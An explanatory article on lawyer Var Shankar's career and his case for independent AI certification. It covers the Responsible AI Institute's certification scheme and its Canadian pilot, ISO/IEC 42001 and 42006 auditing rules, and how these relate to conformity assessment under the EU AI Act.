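# Var Shankar on AI certification, conformity assessment and responsible AI standards

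## Var Shankar's career and the basics of certification

Var Shankar is a lawyer who works on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and internal controls that shape how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. He argues that independent certification and international standards should support AI law rather than replace it. On this view, a certificate gives a company's customers and regulators some evidence that it manages its AI with care.

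As of late 2026, Shankar chairs the Council on AI Governance and is a lecturer at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL), according to the World Economic Forum's *Var Shankar*, an undated profile with a 2026 copyright line. The Forum says his work at the Council helps organisations use AI in line with laws, frameworks and good practice. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists him on its own *Var Shankar* page as the Council's founder and a member of an expert group on AI, data and privacy.

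### From banking law to an AI ethics course

Shankar has an undergraduate degree from Duke and a law degree from Harvard. He then worked on capital markets and banking matters at the New York office of Cravath, Swaine & Moore, according to an earlier author page at the World Economic Forum. He gives the fullest account of what came next in Armilla AI's *Decoding AI Ethics and Governance with Var Shankar* (2024), a friendly podcast interview from April of that year. The host, Karthik Ramakrishnan, mentioned that his company had been a partner of Shankar's employer for three years, and he did not press Shankar hard on anything.

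Shankar moved from Cravath to the government of British Columbia and its Exchange Lab. The Government of British Columbia's *Visit the Exchange Lab* describes the Lab as a creative space in Victoria run by the Digital Office in the Ministry of Citizens' Services. He told Ramakrishnan that his work there aimed to make a digital service as accessible and effective as an in-person one, on any device and in several major languages. The province already had a digital identity card, so residents could prove who they were by phone. The pace picked up when Covid-19 arrived. Shankar worked on virtual education and single sign-on, where the government had to buy tools quickly while settling questions of privacy, security and law enforcement policy. He does not draw the connection himself, but the buyer in any certification system is in the same position and has to decide, with little time, whose assurances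 to believe.

Shankar's government work and legal training led to an invitation to help write a course on AI ethics for Kaggle, an online community for data science and machine learning. He published it in 2021 with Alexis Cook, a developer relations engineer at Google. Class Central's page for the course, *Intro to AI Ethics*, lists five lessons, which run from human-centred design to model cards, short documents that give key information about a machine-learning model. In one lesson, students look for bias in a simple model that identifies toxic text. In another, they learn four types of fairness and assess a toy model for judging credit card applications.

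### Where fairness measures meet the law

To write the course, Shankar read the research literature on fairness in machine learning. He read it as a lawyer and recognised many of the terms. But he told Armilla AI that the definitions behind them require a lot of data that companies often do not have, and that collecting or using it would run into legal barriers.

The reason lies in how researchers define fairness. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* explains that "group fairness" requires some aspect of a model's behaviour to be comparable across groups that differ in a sensitive feature such as age or race. In the credit card case, *A* is the applicant's group, *X* is the information the model uses, and *h(X)* = 1 is a decision to approve. One common measure, demographic parity, requires the approval rate P(*h(X)* = 1 | *A* = *a*) to be the same for every group *a*. If a lender approves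 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, it misses parity by 15 percentage points. Calculating that gap requires knowing which applicants are men and which are women.

Other measures require more information. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay (*Y* = 1): P(*h(X)* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*). To calculate it, the lender needs each applicant's group and outcome, but it learns the outcome only for people it approved. It has no repayment record for the applicants it wrongly turned down, who matter most to this comparison.

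Shankar gave no example of the legal barriers in the interview, but there is one in consumer credit. American credit rules have long barred most lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants their race. A card issuer that wants to test its model for racial disparities therefore has to estimate race from something like surnames and addresses, which introduces error. A lender that found a gap between men and women also could not simply set a different cut-off score for each, since that would itself be unequal treatment by sex.

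He made this remark in passing and gave no figures. It shows why a mathematical definition cannot by itself settle what a company ought to do, though not that the measures are useless. Someone has to choose a measure that suits the use, and check that the data exist and that local law allows the company to use them. Shankar later described how an outside assessor should examine an AI system in much the same way, saying that the assessor looks at what the organisation did "given its use case and given its jurisdiction".

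### The Responsible AI Institute and after

The Responsible AI Institute is a non-profit that develops assessments and a certification programme for AI systems. Its corporate members include Amazon Web Services and Boston Consulting Group. Shankar joined through Ashley Casovan, then its executive director, who had earlier worked on the Canadian government's directive on automated decision-making. He led the policy, delivery and customer success team from March 2022, and on 12 October 2023 the Responsible AI Institute (2023) announced that he would succeed Casovan as executive director. While in that role, he also belonged to the Certification Working Group, according to a speaker biography from the AI Data Analytics Network.

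He held the top job for about seven months. On 14 May 2024 Enzai, a Belfast startup, announced that it had hired him as Chief AI and Privacy Officer to build up its new New York office. Cluer (2024), in *Enzai announces major push into the US with senior hire*, explains that Enzai sells software that companies can use to keep an inventory of their AI systems, apply policies to them and measure compliance. Shankar was still there that October, when GRC World Forums' *Chief AI and Privacy Officer, Enzai* listed him for a session on American AI regulation. In his slides *AI Governance and the Future of Work*, from about the same time, he also gave an affiliation with GRAIL and stated that he was speaking in a personal capacity. By 2026 his profiles listed him at the Council on AI Governance.

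The Spring 2026 syllabus for Purdue University's *POL 52801*, a course on how organisations govern technology and AI, lists the instructor as Daniel Schiff or Var Shankar, "depending on semester", so it is unclear who taught it that spring. Students take the role of AI governance lead at a publicly traded company and write a 10-to-12-page strategy for its board. Shankar co-wrote two of the required readings, including one with Phil Dawson of Armilla AI on standards and certification in a competitive world. Students are also expected to form a view on whether corporate AI governance advances society's objectives at all.

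The Institute and Enzai both stood to gain if companies wanted more assessment of their AI. That does not make Shankar's case wrong, and his work there gave him a close view of the practical problems. But his accounts of what organisations ask for are mostly based on those that had already sought help.

### From a standard to a certificate

Certification is older than AI and works in much the same way across industries. It starts with a *standard*, a document of agreed requirements or guidance that a recognised body has approved. Following a standard is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Conformity assessment* is checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, whoever does the checking. *Certification* is a narrower term for when an independent body formally states that the requirements are met.

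Food safety is an example of how the parts work together. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes ISO 22000, a standard for managing food safety written by committees of experts. It requires a producer to identify where its food could become dangerous, put controls at those points, monitor them and keep records. ISO itself does not issue certificates.

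To follow the standard, a dairy has to turn these general requirements into its own routines. It might identify bacteria in raw milk as a hazard, decide to control them by heating the milk to 72°C for 15 seconds, and use a sensor to log every batch. It also has to decide what staff do when a batch falls short and who signs off on the decision.

Next the dairy hires a *certification body*, an organisation that audits applicants. The auditors read the temperature logs, watch the line and ask the staff what they would do if the heater failed. They then list the shortfalls against the standard, which the dairy has to fix. If the result is good enough, the certification body issues a certificate, typically for three years with yearly visits in between. The *certification scheme* is the set of rules for what the auditors assess, against which requirements, and with what follow-up.

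The dairy pays the certification body, and a strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one. *Accreditation* is meant to address this conflict of interest. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks whether the certification body's auditors know the subject, its decisions are free of commercial pressure and its procedures are sound. It also sends its own staff to watch some of the audits. If it is satisfied, it recognises the certification body as competent and impartial, and it can withdraw that recognition later.

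A supermarket at the end of the chain relies on the certificate to buy milk from a dairy it has never seen, which saves it the cost of sending inspectors to every supplier. A public regulator may rely on the certification too, and some food regulators inspect members of approved schemes less often. Food law still applies to a certified dairy, so the authorities can close the plant if the milk makes people ill.

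The supermarket can trust the certificate only as far as it can trust the weakest part of this arrangement. If the standard is vague, the certificate means little, however careful the audit. Scope also matters, because an ISO 22000 certificate covers how the dairy manages safety and does not mean that anyone has tested each bottle. Scope varies in AI certification too. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers how an organisation governs its AI, while a product certificate would cover one particular system.

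### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, the dairy checks its own work against the standard and concludes that it complies. This costs little and the assessors know the plant, but they have an incentive to judge it favorably. In a customer assessment, a buyer such as the supermarket sends its own inspector. The buyer bears part of the risk, but this approach is hard to scale, since a supplier with fifty large customers could face fifty inspections, and small customers cannot afford to inspect anyone. In an independent assessment, the only kind that can lead to certification, a body that neither makes nor buys the milk does the work once and many buyers can use the result.

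In his Armilla AI interview, Shankar said one set of questions can serve more than one of these purposes. A company can answer the Institute's assessment of an AI system internally, deal with the risks that come up and keep the answers on file. If it needs more assurance, it can have a third party go through the same questions and certify the system. He suggested that this makes sense for a system with many users, or for an early or experimental product whose maker wants to send a signal to investors, government or consumers. The Institute would own the scheme and leave the audit to another organisation, much as ISO leaves the dairy's audit to the certification body.

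The Institute also had a supplier assessment. Shankar said that organisations often do not know where their AI risk comes from. They may buy an AI platform or build a system themselves, but employees also use public tools on their own, and vendors add AI functions to software that the organisation bought long ago. A supplier check at the time of purchase would miss functions added later, and so would a certificate, unless the scheme required auditors to look again after a significant change.

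### Standards as soft law

Shankar divides the rules for AI into three layers. The bottom layer is existing law, on discrimination or privacy for example, which applies to AI as to anything else; as he put it, there is "no carve out for AI". Above it are new statutes written for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act. The top layer is *soft law*, the lawyers' term for standards, codes and certification schemes that guide conduct but are not in themselves binding law. He places ISO/IEC 42001, the Institute's certification programme and the G7 code of conduct (voluntary commitments for developers of advanced AI) in this layer.

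The boundary between these layers is not always firm. Once the supermarket writes ISO 22000 into its contracts, the dairy is bound by contract to follow it, and a legislature can do something similar by referring to a standard in a statute. Shankar called the international instruments "the glue" and hoped that a company could build its processes and reporting around a common set of terms, then use them to answer to the EU, the United States, Canada and Britain without starting again each time.

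Shankar still sees a role for government. In the same interview, he welcomed Canada's plan to spend $2 billion on AI computing capacity and said the public should have a part in developing advanced models as well as in regulating them. He said the Institute's own templates, assessments and certification programme make compliance easier but do not shift the duty to comply.

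## The case for independent AI certification

On 5 August 2022 the World Economic Forum published *This underestimated tool could make AI innovation safer*, which Shankar wrote with Ashley Casovan, then his boss at the Responsible AI Institute. They argued that certification programmes should be a critical part of any regulatory approach to AI. They said subject experts should develop the programmes, independent third parties should deliver them, and the work should leave an auditable trail.

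Casovan and Shankar start with the difficulties lawmakers face. Lawmakers have to reduce harm without stifling useful products, understand what AI does in countless settings, and deal with the "pacing problem", in which technology tends to move faster than the rules for it. The article contrasts a chatbot that enrols people in health insurance with a self-driving car. A law that covers both has to be general, so someone still has to work out what responsible use means for each. Certification gives that job to specialists, who can write different questions for each and revise them more often than a parliament amends a law.

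Another argument for certification is economic. An insurer that buys the chatbot cannot inspect the training data or watch the vendor test it, and every vendor will claim that its product is safe. Careful vendors then struggle to recover the cost of their care. If an outside auditor has seen the evidence, the insurer can tell which vendors are careful. *AI Certification*, by Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, presents certification as a way to reduce such gaps in information, and the Institute cited the paper in support of its own programme.

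All this depends on the certificate being hard to get without deserving it. Casovan and Shankar also go too far when they write that a certified organisation could "prove" that its system complies with the applicable regulations. A certificate is evidence of compliance, but courts and regulators decide what the law requires.

### The scheme on paper

Two months earlier, the Institute had published the rules of its scheme in *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022). The scheme covers one AI system in a particular use, such as automated lending. According to the Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (2022), the scheme has 89 questions under six headings: system operations, explainability, accountability, consumer protection, bias and fairness, and robustness. Before an audit, the Institute adapts the questions to that use. When it did this with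 a lender, it found a risk that an opaque system would make it harder for customers to spot errors in their eligibility, loan amount or price.

The applicant has to support every answer with documents. The auditor scores each answer 0 ("needs improvement"), 1 ("satisfactory"), 3 ("good") or 5 ("excellent"), and the system passes if it earns at least half the available points under every heading. A system with "satisfactory" answers throughout would earn only 20% and fail. Three "good" answers for every "satisfactory" one would be just enough, since (3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 20 = 50%. The total score sets the level of the certificate, up to platinum at 80%.

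A strong score on robustness therefore cannot make up for a weak one on fairness. Within a heading, though, a high score can offset a low one. Bias and fairness, for example, covers bias impacts, bias training and bias testing. If each carried the same number of points, an applicant could score nothing on testing, get full marks on the other two and pass with 67%.

Applicants have to recertify every year. If a system fails, the Institute suspends its certificate for at least six months, and the organisation cannot switch auditors in the meantime, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. The Institute also suspends a certificate if a government regulator establishes a clear link between the system and illegal or harmful activity. The rule on score disputes is oddly generous to applicants, who win automatically if the audit firm takes more than 120 days to decide.

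Shankar outlined the same division of labour to Armilla AI in April 2024, in which "somebody else who's not the institute" delivers the certification. The Institute's undated *Frequently asked questions* page adds that this third party must be accredited.

### One pilot and a provisional certificate

In mid-2022 the Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body, was reviewing the lending scheme. The Institute expected a joint review with the American and British accreditors to follow. ION Analytics later reported, in *First independent certification of responsible AI launches*, that the Council appeared ready to approve the scheme by summer 2023. Ernst & Young (EY) and other accredited firms could then license it and certify lenders.

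The Council ran a pilot in 2023 at ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta. EY assessed how ATB manages AI as a whole, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The Institute assessed one system, a recommender that suggests the "next best conversation" for staff to have with a customer. According to *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, the Institute adapted the questions to the recommender, reviewed ATB's documents with technical help from the compliance company Fairly AI, and scored the answers. It then gave the system a "provisional" certification.

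So the Institute did the job that its design reserves for another party. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) confirms that the Institute had a testing partner "but not a formal auditor". ATB was also a member of the Institute and had built its responsible AI practice with the Institute's support.

The pilot was still useful. The Institute could not coach ATB during the pilot, and it removed or changed about five of roughly 100 questions as a result. But the pilot could not show whether two independent auditors would give the same system the same score, or whether systems that pass do less harm. The recommender was also an easy case, since the participants classed it as low-risk and adjusted the required scores to match.

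EY and ATB had the most trouble finding all the AI that ATB used. Some of it was built into vendors' software or came from open-source tools, and teams outside the usual technical groups had built their own models. Shankar has described the same problem among the Institute's members. It limits how useful a system certificate is to a buyer, because an organisation can only submit for certification the systems it knows about.

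There appears to be no public record that the Canadian, American or British accreditor accredited the Institute's scheme, although the FAQ page calls its assessments "accredited". There also appears to be no public count of certified systems, and ATB's recommender is the only named example found. The Standards Council focused instead on the organisation-level standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Sartoretto (2025) reports in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that the Council accredited its first certification body for that standard, MHM Advisory.

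### From certificates to badges

In April 2025, about a year after Shankar left, the Responsible AI Institute announced a badge system with separate credentials for machine learning, generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. By 2026 the institute's home page read, "We issue badges, not certifications." Yet its *Verification Badges* page still describes a "certification process" with four levels, so a buyer could easily misunderstand what a badge means.

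The Institute also offers TrustX, a programme for verifying individual AI agents, and in 2026 it opened a laboratory to test whether agents stay within set boundaries. Testing what a system does is an advance on scoring documents about it. But only members in the Institute's "Large Enterprise" and "Strategic Partner" tiers can get TrustX verification.

### What the working group found missing

The Institute, the World Economic Forum and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute had set up the Certification Working Group. In their launch announcement, *Independent Certification Working Group Launched for Advancing Responsible AI*, they said it would lead the development of a globally recognised certification programme. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2024), is mostly about what such a programme would need first.

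Shankar was one of 19 named contributors, who came from organizations including universities, EY, the telecoms company TELUS and several AI firms. The report presents the outcome of their discussions, so its recommendations are not necessarily his views or those of the contributors' employers.

The group described AI certification as "almost ready but not running yet". Weak demand was a large part of the problem. Certification bodies will not train auditors and develop methods unless they expect applicants, and companies will not prepare for an audit unless buyers or regulators care about the result.

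Even with more demand, auditors would need to know what to look for. The group found that early standards for governing AI covered how an organisation makes decisions but not whether it should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. A lender could follow an orderly process and still deploy a model that treats some applicants unfairly. The group thought that governments should settle such questions, rather than standards committees, because governments have democratic legitimacy. This is a strong argument for Shankar's view that certification should support law.

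Responsibility is also hard to trace along the supply chain. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort patients by urgency. One company trained the underlying model, a second adapted it for medicine and a third hosts it. If the assistant misses heart attacks in women, the auditor needs to know which company should have tested for that and who holds the records. The group found no agreed way to answer such questions.

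### The group's four recommendations

The group's first recommendation was that governments set the objectives and hire people who understand both AI and conformity assessment. The group noted that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch had catalogued more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI. If each vendor can choose its own framework, buyers cannot compare their certificates. Governments could also license certification bodies that meet public objectives, or give them safe-harbour status.

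The second was to create demand, above all through public procurement. The group thought that a large enough agency could build momentum even by giving informal notice that it would require certificates in a year or two. Auditors could then invest with some confidence, and vendors would have time to prepare. Governments could also require certification for high-risk uses, and large companies could ask their suppliers for it. The group saw insurance as another source of demand, and gave Armilla AI's warranties as an example. Armilla had an interest in that idea, and Phil Dawson, who worked there, was a contributor.

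Procurement is the most practical of these proposals because governments already buy a lot of software and can set conditions without a new statute. But if an agency demands certificates before good standards and trained auditors exist, it will mostly get paperwork, and small vendors will be least able to afford it.

Demand may have grown since. The World Economic Forum (2025) stated that procurement teams in healthcare, infrastructure and government increasingly require certification evidence. But the Forum was encouraging companies to "market trust", so its article is weak evidence of what buyers do. Demand created by law has been slower to arrive. The think tank CEPA noted in 2026 that the EU had postponed some of its most demanding obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

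Third, the group wanted everyone involved to invest in the foundations by finishing a first set of international standards, clarifying which documents are suitable for audits, and developing joint certificates that cover both a product and the management behind it.

The last recommendation was to advance the field further by giving independent researchers access to data about AI systems in use and having governments fund work on better tests. The group also wanted a shared "reference architecture" for dividing responsibility. It pointed to cloud computing documents that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, produced in 2011. Amazon and Microsoft later built on them to explain which security tasks fall to the cloud provider and which to the customer.

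### Why AI systems resist certification

The Schwartz Reisman Institute report lists nine ways in which established certification methods can fail to cover AI systems. These systems differ from products such as kettles, because a kettle that passes a safety test is much like the next thousand off the production line and will change little in a year.

Developers keep changing AI systems, but an auditor examines a particular version. Under an annual scheme, the vendor could replace the model several times before the next audit. A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. If a lender trained its model on borrowers from years of low interest rates, the model's predictions may become less accurate once rates rise.

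The outputs of many AI systems also depend partly on chance. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of questions, the probability that it gives none in 300 independent test questions is about 5% (0.99^300). An auditor who sees no harmful answers in such a test can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble those that real users ask.

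Finally, many companies make products with components they cannot inspect. A vendor that builds on a model bought from another company may know little about the data behind that model and so be unable to answer the auditor's questions. ATB told the Standards Council that it was hard to ensure its suppliers took a responsible approach, even with policies for managing vendors' models.

The working group suggested relying on process analysis, impact assessment, risk treatment and ongoing surveillance until better tests exist. An auditor of the lender would look at how staff approve a new version of the model, who would suffer from a wrongful refusal and what the lender does to prevent one. The auditor would also check that someone keeps comparing the model's predictions with actual repayments. For models that change, the group pointed to American recommendations that manufacturers of medical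 software describe planned changes in advance.

These measures are sensible, but they change what a certificate means. A buyer learns that the lender has a good way of catching errors, and learns much less about how often its model makes them. The buyer still needs test results from conditions like its own to estimate the error rate.

### Who pays and who decides

In *Practical support for responsible AI governance*, the Institute describes itself as an independent non-profit with "no commercial stake in your AI systems". This independence has some value, since an assessor that sold AI products could favour its own customers. But the Institute gets its money mainly from annual membership fees, according to its FAQ page, and its members include companies that build and buy AI. If it failed a large member's system, it could lose that member's fee.

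People from the industries concerned also help write the criteria. In 2022 an American Express employee co-chaired the Responsible AI Institute's working group on lending, and an employee of Workday, which sells human resources software, co-chaired its group on human resources. In 2026 the Institute lists staff of U.S. Bank and NatWest as chairs in its work on AI agents in finance.

It makes sense to involve people who run lending systems because they know how those systems go wrong. ISO's committees rely on industry experts too. The Institute also brought in academics and civil society groups, and it had a Working Council to review the scheme independently. But Craig Shank chaired both that council and the Certification Working Group, so their scrutiny was not entirely separate.

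It is acceptable for companies to help write the rules if someone else judges compliance. The 2022 design only partly separated these roles. Outside firms would carry out the audits, but the Institute would train and accredit them and have the final say in unresolved disputes. A national accreditor would have added a check from a body with no members to please, so the apparent lack of such accreditation is a more serious weakness than the lack of a long list of certified systems. TrustX makes the problem worse because the Institute will verify agents only for high-tier members.

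The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) treats financing, monitoring and enforcement as separate parts of its proposed AI certification mechanism. The Institute could take a smaller step and publish how many applicants it rejects. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether its members are all doing well or its standards are too low.

### Turning NIST's guidance into a test

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on identifying and reducing the risks of AI. The working group named the framework when urging publishers of such guidance to state whether anyone should use their documents for conformity assessment. The group warned that most guidance was not written for that purpose, but that people were already misusing it that way. Ten days after the report came out, Shankar told Armilla AI that all of the Institute's materials "map very closely" to the NIST framework.

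The two positions are compatible if the Institute uses the framework as a guide to what its questions should cover. NIST advises organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. An auditor cannot pass or fail a lender on that advice alone, because it doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. A certification scheme has to specify both. It might require a credit card issuer to report its approval rates for men and women over the past year and justify any gap above five percentage points. The auditor would then check the lender against that requirement. Certifying the lender as "NIST compliant" without setting such a requirement would misuse the framework.

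The Institute did add specific questions, evidence requirements and a 50% pass mark, so Shankar's remark does not contradict the report. The Institute itself chose these details, which turn guidance into a pass or a fail, with advice from the industries it assesses. The Institute's wording is less careful. Its 2022 white paper refers to NIST's "requirements", though the framework is voluntary, and its badge page describes its standards as "aligned with" NIST, ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act. A buyer could take that to mean those bodies had approved the badge.

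## How ISO/IEC 42001 relates to AI law in Europe and Canada

In April 2024, Shankar told Armilla AI that international instruments could be the "glue" between company processes and national rules. He had two in mind, ISO/IEC 42001 and the code of conduct that the G7 governments published in October 2023. The code's eleven actions include testing the most advanced AI systems for serious risks before release and reporting publicly on their limits. Shankar liked it as a picture of best practice, but a lender with an ordinary credit-scoring model would find little in it to follow. ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It is also more global, because the countries that take part in ISO include China. Shankar added that this creates challenges for companies that work in different political settings.

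He also thought companies needed the help. While he ran the Responsible AI Institute, MIT Sloan Management Review asked him whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. He answered "Disagree", and wrote that organisations had to plan for the long term while reacting quickly to new developments, and follow emerging standards "without getting lost in overlapping requirements and controls". He gave no figures, but his answer explains the appeal of a single common standard. How well ISO/IEC 42001 can serve as that standard depends on how much work a certified company still has to do when a regulator asks about a particular AI system.

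### What the standard requires

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical and electronic standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. A Canadian lender might, for example, build a model to score people who apply for credit and want to sell it to banks in the EU. To meet the standard, the lender would first decide which parts of its business the AI management system will cover and its role in each, such as developer or user. Senior managers would then adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what.

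The next step is planning. Davies explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that the lender needs one process for assessing and treating risks and another for assessing each system's impact on individuals and society. The impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse, such as a landlord using the credit score to choose tenants when the lender never tested it for that. The lender also has to make sure its staff are competent, monitor how well the whole arrangement works, run internal audits, have management review the results and correct what has gone wrong.

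An annex lists controls on matters such as the origin and quality of data, event logs, information for users and the division of responsibility with suppliers. The lender may leave out a control if it can justify the choice, and it records these decisions in a "statement of applicability".

Davies calls the standard "light on detail", and the lender decides much of the substance. Suppose the lender chooses to investigate whenever the model's approval rates for two age groups differ by more than ten percentage points. A nine-point gap would not trigger an investigation, and an auditor who finds that staff followed the rule will usually have no fault to report. A competitor could set its limit at three points and hold the same certificate. This flexibility lets the standard work in any country, which suits multinationals, but it is also why Davies warns that the standard cannot substitute for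 compliance with local law.

### Auditors, accreditation and uptake

As in the dairy's certification, the auditors first check the lender's documents and readiness, then whether the lender does what the documents describe. ISO/IEC (2025) later published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets detailed rules for the certification bodies.

Under these rules, an auditor needs at least 24 hours of audit training and at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, with a year related to AI either within those four years or in addition to them. A team leader normally needs to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, though three information security audits are accepted instead until the end of 2027. A year of AI-related work may be enough to tell whether a lender follows its own procedures, but it is little preparation for judging whether the lender has validated a credit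 model properly. That judgment therefore depends heavily on the other members of the team, who must together cover the technical areas in the audit.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certification body may not advise a client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out the client's internal audits under another name. Such a rule would probably have kept the Responsible AI Institute from certifying ATB Financial, whose AI practice it had helped to build. The certification body must also ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If it cannot audit the client adequately without that material, it must postpone the audit.

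Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide which certification bodies are competent. According to CEPA, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026, and its Canadian counterpart has also accredited one. CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders, though some certificates cover only parts of a company's AI operations. Demand has clearly grown since 2024, when the Certification Working Group described it as weak. But these are large technology companies with corporate customers to reassure, so their example does not show that a mid-sized lender would find certification worth the cost.

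### What the lender's certificate leaves open

If the lender gets its certificate and approaches a bank in Spain, the bank can reasonably conclude that an independent auditor found a working system for managing AI within the stated scope. The certificate doesn't show how often the scoring model is wrong. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the lender cannot present its model as certified.

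If the lender trained the model on data from Canadians, most of whom have credit cards, the model may rate applicants without a credit card history as riskier. In Spain, it might turn down reliable borrowers who have always paid by debit card. A good impact assessment would identify this risk before the lender entered a new market, but the bank cannot tell from the certificate whether the lender's assessment did.

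The EU's AI Act deals with the model itself. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those for detecting fraud. It also covers providers established outside the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under the high-risk rules, the lender's data must be sufficiently representative of the people the model will score and take account of where the bank will use it. Canadian data alone would be hard to defend. The lender also has to:

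- keep a risk management process for the model throughout its life;
- write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the model;
- achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, and appoint a representative in the EU;
- assess the model's conformity, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the model in an EU database;
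- monitor the model after sale and report serious incidents.

The Spanish bank has duties of its own, including an assessment of the model's effect on fundamental rights.

Much of the lender's work for ISO/IEC 42001 would be useful here. The lender could include its impact assessment, data records and logs in the technical documentation, and it would already have people responsible for keeping them up to date. To that extent, Shankar's comparison to glue is accurate.

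The lender would still have to reassess its risks, because the two texts define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can include a threat to the lender's profits. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A lender that wrongly refuses a reliable applicant loses one small loan, so the refusal might rank low in a risk register built around business objectives, even though the applicant could lose a home. The standard's separate impact assessment should identify this harm, but the standard gives the lender more freedom than the Act does in deciding how to respond.

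A standard or certificate also cannot give a company legal permission to use data. Shankar had noticed that fairness measures need data that companies may not be allowed to use. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new article of the Act that lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The lender could use this article to test its model for ethnic disparities.

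### Harmonised standards

The AI Act gives legal effect to only some standards. As the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, it first asks one or more of the recognised European standards organisations to write a standard. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if the review is favourable, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows such a *harmonised standard* benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider that uses another method has to explain how that method satisfies the law.

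ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption. The first standard to give it for high-risk systems is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Disputes about who writes these standards continue, and in late November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

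EN 18286 follows Article 17 of the Act, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. In slides for a July webinar, BSI (2026) compared that list with existing standards and found that they do not match it as written. For example, Article 17 requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, and BSI left the ISO/IEC 42001 column blank on that point. BSI sells certification and training, so it gains if companies need both standards. But the gap is real, and it exists because a standard for use in every country cannot set out how to comply with one region's law.

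If the Canadian lender also adopts EN 18286, the presumption will cover only its quality management. It will still have to show that its data suit Spanish borrowers and that its model is accurate enough. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as part of a broader suite, and other standards in that suite are meant to cover these matters.

CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, and warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors. The amended Act eases this burden somewhat by requiring a quality management system to be proportionate to the provider's size. Banks under EU financial supervision get more relief, because the Act treats compliance with their existing governance rules as meeting most of Article 17. The Canadian lender could rely on this only if those rules applied to it too.

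### Who checks a high-risk system

Under the EU AI Act, a lender assesses its own model for deciding who gets a loan, using a procedure called *internal control*. The lender verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outsider has to approve the model before sale, though a market surveillance authority can investigate later.

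Some other systems need a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated for the purpose. The route depends on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment and other non-biometric uses listed in Annex III | The provider, through internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
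| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Standards can therefore determine whether anyone independent assesses the product.

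The EU first planned to apply the rules for credit scoring in August 2026 and those for AI in products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates. According to its preamble, the reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Shankar's account of standards supporting law is accurate but incomplete, because in this case late standards helped delay the law.

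The delay also means that if the lender puts its model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that model only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless, but the Spanish bank is a private buyer. The bank could use an older model for years without the protection of those rules, and would have to ask for test results itself.

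### Certifying the model as well as the lender

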